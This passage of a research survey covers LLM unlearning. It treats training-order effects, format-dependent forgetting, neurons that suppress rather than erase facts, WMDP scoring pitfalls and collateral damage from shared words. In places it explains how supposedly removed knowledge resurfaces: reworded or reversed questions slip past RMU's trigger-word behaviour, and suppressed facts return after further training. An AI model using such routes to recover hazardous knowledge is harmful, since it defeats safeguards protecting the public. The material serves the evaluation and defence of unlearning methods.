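All six models were trained on the same data, and the researchers applied the same unlearning procedure to each, so the difference in outcome must come from the order of training. Each model therefore needs its own test with paraphrases, because a method that removes all phrasings of an answer from one model may not do so in another, even one trained on identical data. Someone who downloads a model may not know its training order.

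The order of the training stages also affects whether unlearning can match retraining. Leaving out the target stage reduces the six orders to two (refusal then paraphrase, and paraphrase then refusal), with three models in each group. Retraining without the target would give the same model for all three models in a group, apart from random variation. Yet in each group, unlearning removed only the target from two models and both unsafe answers from the third.

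If unlearning is judged by comparison with a model retrained without the target, losing only the target may be the right outcome. The retrained model would still have learned the paraphrase, so it would probably still give it. Removing the effect of particular examples can therefore require the opposite result from stopping a model from helping with dangerous requests.

Yu and colleagues also proved that matching retraining is impossible in a simpler setting, linear regression. Take two models trained on the same data in opposite orders, and let Δ be the difference between their parameters. One step of gradient ascent on the squared error of the forget set, with inputs X, k examples and step size η, changes the difference to

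(I + M)Δ, where M = (2η/k) XᵀX

Subtracting one model's update from the other's cancels the correct answers. Along any direction that the forget set covers, the difference between the models grows by a fixed factor at every step. If the factor is 1.1, the difference is about 117 times as large after 50 steps, so the two models can't both be close to the same retrained model. The proof covers methods that use only the forget set, so it doesn't rule out methods that also use a retain set.

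In a larger experiment, Yu and colleagues made models with 1 to 14 billion parameters unlearn refusals instead. They had trained each model in four stages, varying only the position of the refusal stage. Unlearning was usually slowest when that stage came last. In Llama-3.1-8B, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of 21 refusal phrases by 14.9 when the model had learned refusals first, but by only 2.9 when it had learned them last.

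Faster unlearning often did more damage to other abilities. Both unsafe answers in the phrasing experiment may therefore have become less likely partly because of stronger general disruption. The disruption wasn't uniform, since the refusal stayed more likely than either unsafe answer. Also tracking the likelihood of unrelated text would show how much of the drop was specific to compliance.

### When the question changes format

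Changing a question's format can also expose knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove. In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) made models unlearn facts about 200 well-known people, then asked for the facts in several formats. The table shows how much the probability of the correct answer fell in Llama-3-8B, relative to its original value. Ideally the first three figures would be high and the last close to zero.

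| Method | Direct question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Direct question on another subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42.5% | 49.0% | 20.0% | 8.4% |
| NPO | 46.8% | 53.4% | 19.6% | 6.4% |
| Rejection tuning | 58.1% | 34.0% | 5.7% | 48.1% |
| Direct preference optimization | 48.9% | 27.3% | 4.5% | 33.0% |
| Concept redirection | 71.5% | 59.6% | 24.5% | 3.5% |

Rejection tuning looks like the best of the four older methods on direct questions, the format closest to its training data. But it barely affected multiple-choice answers, and it reduced correct answers on other subjects almost as much as on the targets. The model seems mostly to have learned to refuse short factual questions. This damage showed up on a general knowledge test with open questions, but hardly at all on a multiple-choice one.

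The effects of gradient ascent and NPO carried over better from direct questions to fill-in-the-blank questions than to multiple-choice questions, because the first two formats require the model to produce the words that training had made less likely. A multiple-choice answer is a letter such as "A", which the training had not targeted.

Concept redirection, Ye and colleagues' own method, edits one layer to turn the activation for one person's name, such as Stephen King, into the activation for another, such as Donald Trump. The edit acts on the concept wherever it appears, which may be why it works across more formats. But the multiple-choice figure shows that much of the knowledge remained usable.

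### Neurons that learn to hide knowledge

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked inside models for signs of suppression. They measured each neuron's influence on the probability P of a correct answer as

A = h × ∂P/∂h

where h is the neuron's activation. A positive A means that the neuron supports the answer, and a negative A means that it works against it. Removal should shrink the positive influences. Suppression can leave them alone and add negative ones.

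Suppose one neuron adds 5 to the score of the correct answer. Unlearning could reduce its contribution to 0, or leave it at 5 and make another neuron contribute −5. The total is 0 either way, so the model's answers look the same. But in the second case, if later training halves the other neuron's contribution, half of the original score returns.

Yang and colleagues call the second neuron in such a case a spurious unlearning neuron. They made Llama-3.2-3B unlearn facts about celebrities with gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and other methods. In most cases, negative influence grew more than positive influence shrank. The measure should, if anything, bias the results the other way, because the slope of P tends to shrink as P falls, which makes every influence look smaller after unlearning, even when the knowledge is intact.

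The proposed remedy, SSIUU, penalizes changes to the influence of neurons that already suppress the answer, so training has to reduce the influence of neurons that promote it. Adding SSIUU to gradient ascent with a retain set raised accuracy on the retained facts from 81.0% to 84.7% in Llama and from 62.1% to 75.9% in Qwen-2.5-3B. The unlearning also lasted better under further training. These results concern single facts, and a dangerous procedure with many steps may not depend on so few identifiable neurons.

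### What multiple-choice tests can show

The usual test for dangerous knowledge is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). It consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on subjects such as biosecurity and cybersecurity, so random guessing scores 25%. A high score after unlearning shows that knowledge remains, but a score near 25% is harder to interpret because a model can also fail by refusing to answer or writing gibberish.

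Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) distinguished lost knowledge from disrupted answer formatting in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*. They compared several unlearning methods, including RMU, ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) and TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance), on the biosecurity questions. They counted an answer's format as valid only if the model's next token was A, B, C or D, and scored invalid answers at 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing.

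| Zephyr-7B | Answers in a valid format | Accuracy of valid answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 66.5% |
| RMU | 40% | about 40% | about 30% |
| ELM | 90% | about 30% | about 30% |

RMU and ELM have the same overall score for different reasons. ELM usually gave a valid answer that was wrong. RMU gave a valid answer only 40% of the time, but 40% of those answers were right, which is more than guessing would explain. The scoring rule counts its invalid answers as 25% correct, so RMU's overall score of 31% (0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 25%) depends heavily on that rule.

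Jang and colleagues also recorded which of the four answer letters the model rated most likely, regardless of what it wrote, to check whether format errors were hiding knowledge. Across methods, the accuracy of these letters closely followed that of the written answers. Probes trained on RMU's activations also found no meaningful information about the correct answers. So RMU did cause format errors, but they don't seem to hide much intact knowledge. With ELM, however, both the answers and the probes were much more accurate when the same questions were presented in certain ways, which suggests that the knowledge was suppressed rather than removed.

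With TAR, the model still answered in a valid format and the unlearning held up when questions were reworded, but scores on a short test of general knowledge also fell. Some of the apparent forgetting may therefore be a loss of general ability. Interpreting a WMDP score requires at least two other measures, the share of valid answers and a score on harmless questions.

WMDP scores also can't show that unlearning removed the knowledge in the forget set, the texts used for unlearning. *SHRED* (2026) reports that at most 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions have a correct answer containing a keyword from those texts. Only one of the first five matches involved the same knowledge, and others merely shared a word. Five matches are too few for an estimate, but if unlearning lowers scores across the whole test, much of the drop probably comes from broadly disrupting the model's knowledge of the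 subject, not from removing particular facts.

Scores below chance are also suspect, because a model can consistently avoid the correct answers only if it has information about which ones they are. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 14.2 for economics on what it calls a WMDP auxiliary task, which is not the hazardous-knowledge test itself. If this is percentage accuracy on four-option questions, where guessing would score about 25%, the model is avoiding the correct answers.

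### Separate objectives for toxicity and knowledge

Toxic language is largely a matter of tone and word choice, but dangerous knowledge can be expressed in any tone. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, argue that the two need different unlearning objectives. They cite evidence that the places where models store facts stay largely the same through later training, while directions for refusal change substantially. This fits the earlier finding that a model's judgment of harm can survive fine-tuning that stops its refusals.

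To remove knowledge, they modified RMU so that its losses depend only on each activation's direction, not its length. The model also learns the balance α during training. When they tried the same loss on toxic text, toxicity fell by only 2% to 3%.

They therefore designed a separate objective for toxicity. They trained a probe for toxic language at each of nine layers, then penalized

Σ (hᵢ · wᵢ)²

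where hᵢ is the activation at layer i for the last token of a toxic text and wᵢ is that layer's probe direction. The penalty is zero when every activation is at right angles to its probe direction. This lowered toxicity by 6% to 24%. Most pairs of probe directions from different layers had a cosine below 0.5, so a single direction would have missed much of the signal.

Atil and colleagues combine forgetting and general ability into a single score, where higher is better. They multiply a measure of how well the model unlearned by its accuracy on a general knowledge test, corrected for guessing. Both values are between 0 and 1.

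| Model | Knowledge: original | Knowledge: RMU | Knowledge: new method | Toxicity: original | Toxicity: RMU | Toxicity: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The knowledge columns use WMDP. RMU hardly improved on the original in three of the four models, so even the standard method for removing dangerous knowledge is unreliable on recent models. Llama's score of 0.00 implies that its general knowledge fell to about the level of guessing. A WMDP score alone could have made this loss look like excellent unlearning.

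The toxicity results support a separate objective, but the comparison doesn't show why the toxicity method did better. That method uses learned directions at many layers, while RMU uses one random direction, so it might simply be stronger. Applying it to dangerous knowledge would help settle this. The probes were also trained on the same annotated collection as the classifier that scored the results, so some of the improvement may reflect how toxicity was labeled in that collection.

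### Harmless knowledge lost through shared words

Unlearning can also destroy harmless knowledge because that knowledge is worded like the target. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* by making Llama-3.2-3B unlearn the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. The topic was harmless, but the same error could occur when someone removes a model's knowledge of a dangerous virus and still wants it to answer questions about vaccines.

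They wrote several kinds of question that the model should still answer:

- **Same words:** What is the approximate depth of Challenger Deep?
- **Same sentence form:** How many seconds after the starting gun did Usain Bolt finish the 100 meters?
- **Same object:** In what year did the shuttle Challenger first fly?
- **General knowledge:** In what year was Julius Caesar assassinated?

The table shows the share of questions answered correctly after unlearning. The unlearning used direct questions about the disaster and a retain set about other space missions. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set.

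| Method | Same words | Same sentence form | Same object | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 36% | 44% | 86% |
| Gradient difference | 42% | 6% | 0% | 64% |
| NPO | 58% | 26% | 16% | 85% |
| RMU | 56% | 34% | 0% | 84% |
| JensUn++ | 70% | 36% | 0% | 87% |

General knowledge stayed almost unchanged for three of the four methods, so a broad test would have missed most of the damage. After gradient difference, the model lost most of its correct answers to questions that shared only a sentence form with the target. JensUn++, Peleg and colleagues' own method, trains the model to refuse questions about the target. It avoided damaging answers to questions that shared only words or a sentence form with the target, but the model still lost every fact about the shuttle.

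RMU made the clearest vocabulary error, evidently because it had learned to react to the token "Challenger". It produced gibberish on all ten harmless questions that contained the token, including one about the letters in the word. It gave readable answers when the word was in lowercase, though many were wrong.

The same reaction explains why RMU also failed to hide the disaster. When asked direct questions, which contain the word "Challenger", the model revealed only 4% of the target facts. The researchers then reversed the questions, which removed the trigger word, as in "Which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?" The model gave the answer for all of the facts. RMU therefore acted as a vocabulary filter that blocked harmless questions and let through questions about the disaster.

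Better training data helped most methods. Peleg and colleagues added reversed questions to the forget set, and harmless questions with the same words, sentence forms and object to the retain set. After unlearning with gradient difference, the model then answered 45.2% of all retained questions correctly, up from 23.8% and close to the original model's 51.1%. After unlearning with RMU, the model still revealed 96% of the facts when asked reversed questions.

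The results also depended on pairing each harmless question with a target question of the same format, so that the model could not use format to tell which to forget. Gradient difference left 40% of the target facts accessible without this pairing and 4% with it. The 2023 work on gradient ascent had similarly found that a retain set in the same format as the forget set better preserved normal behavior.

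Even a successful refusal can depend on form. When Peleg and colleagues trained JensUn++ to refuse only at the start of an answer, the training loss fell almost to zero, yet the model still revealed 48% of the facts under some wording. Also training it to switch to a refusal partway through an answer reduced this to 0%. The model is still refusing, though, so this doesn't prove that the facts are gone.

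Shared words are one reason unlearning damages knowledge that should be retained. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports more damage to retained examples whose activations lie closer to those of the forget set. *UPCORE* (2025) reports that more widely scattered activations within the forget set predict greater damage elsewhere. Activations can be close because of shared meaning as well as shared wording, so neither measurement alone can show which caused the damage. Peleg and colleagues' questions can separate the two causes, because Challenger Deep has almost nothing in common with the Challenger shuttle disaster except the name.
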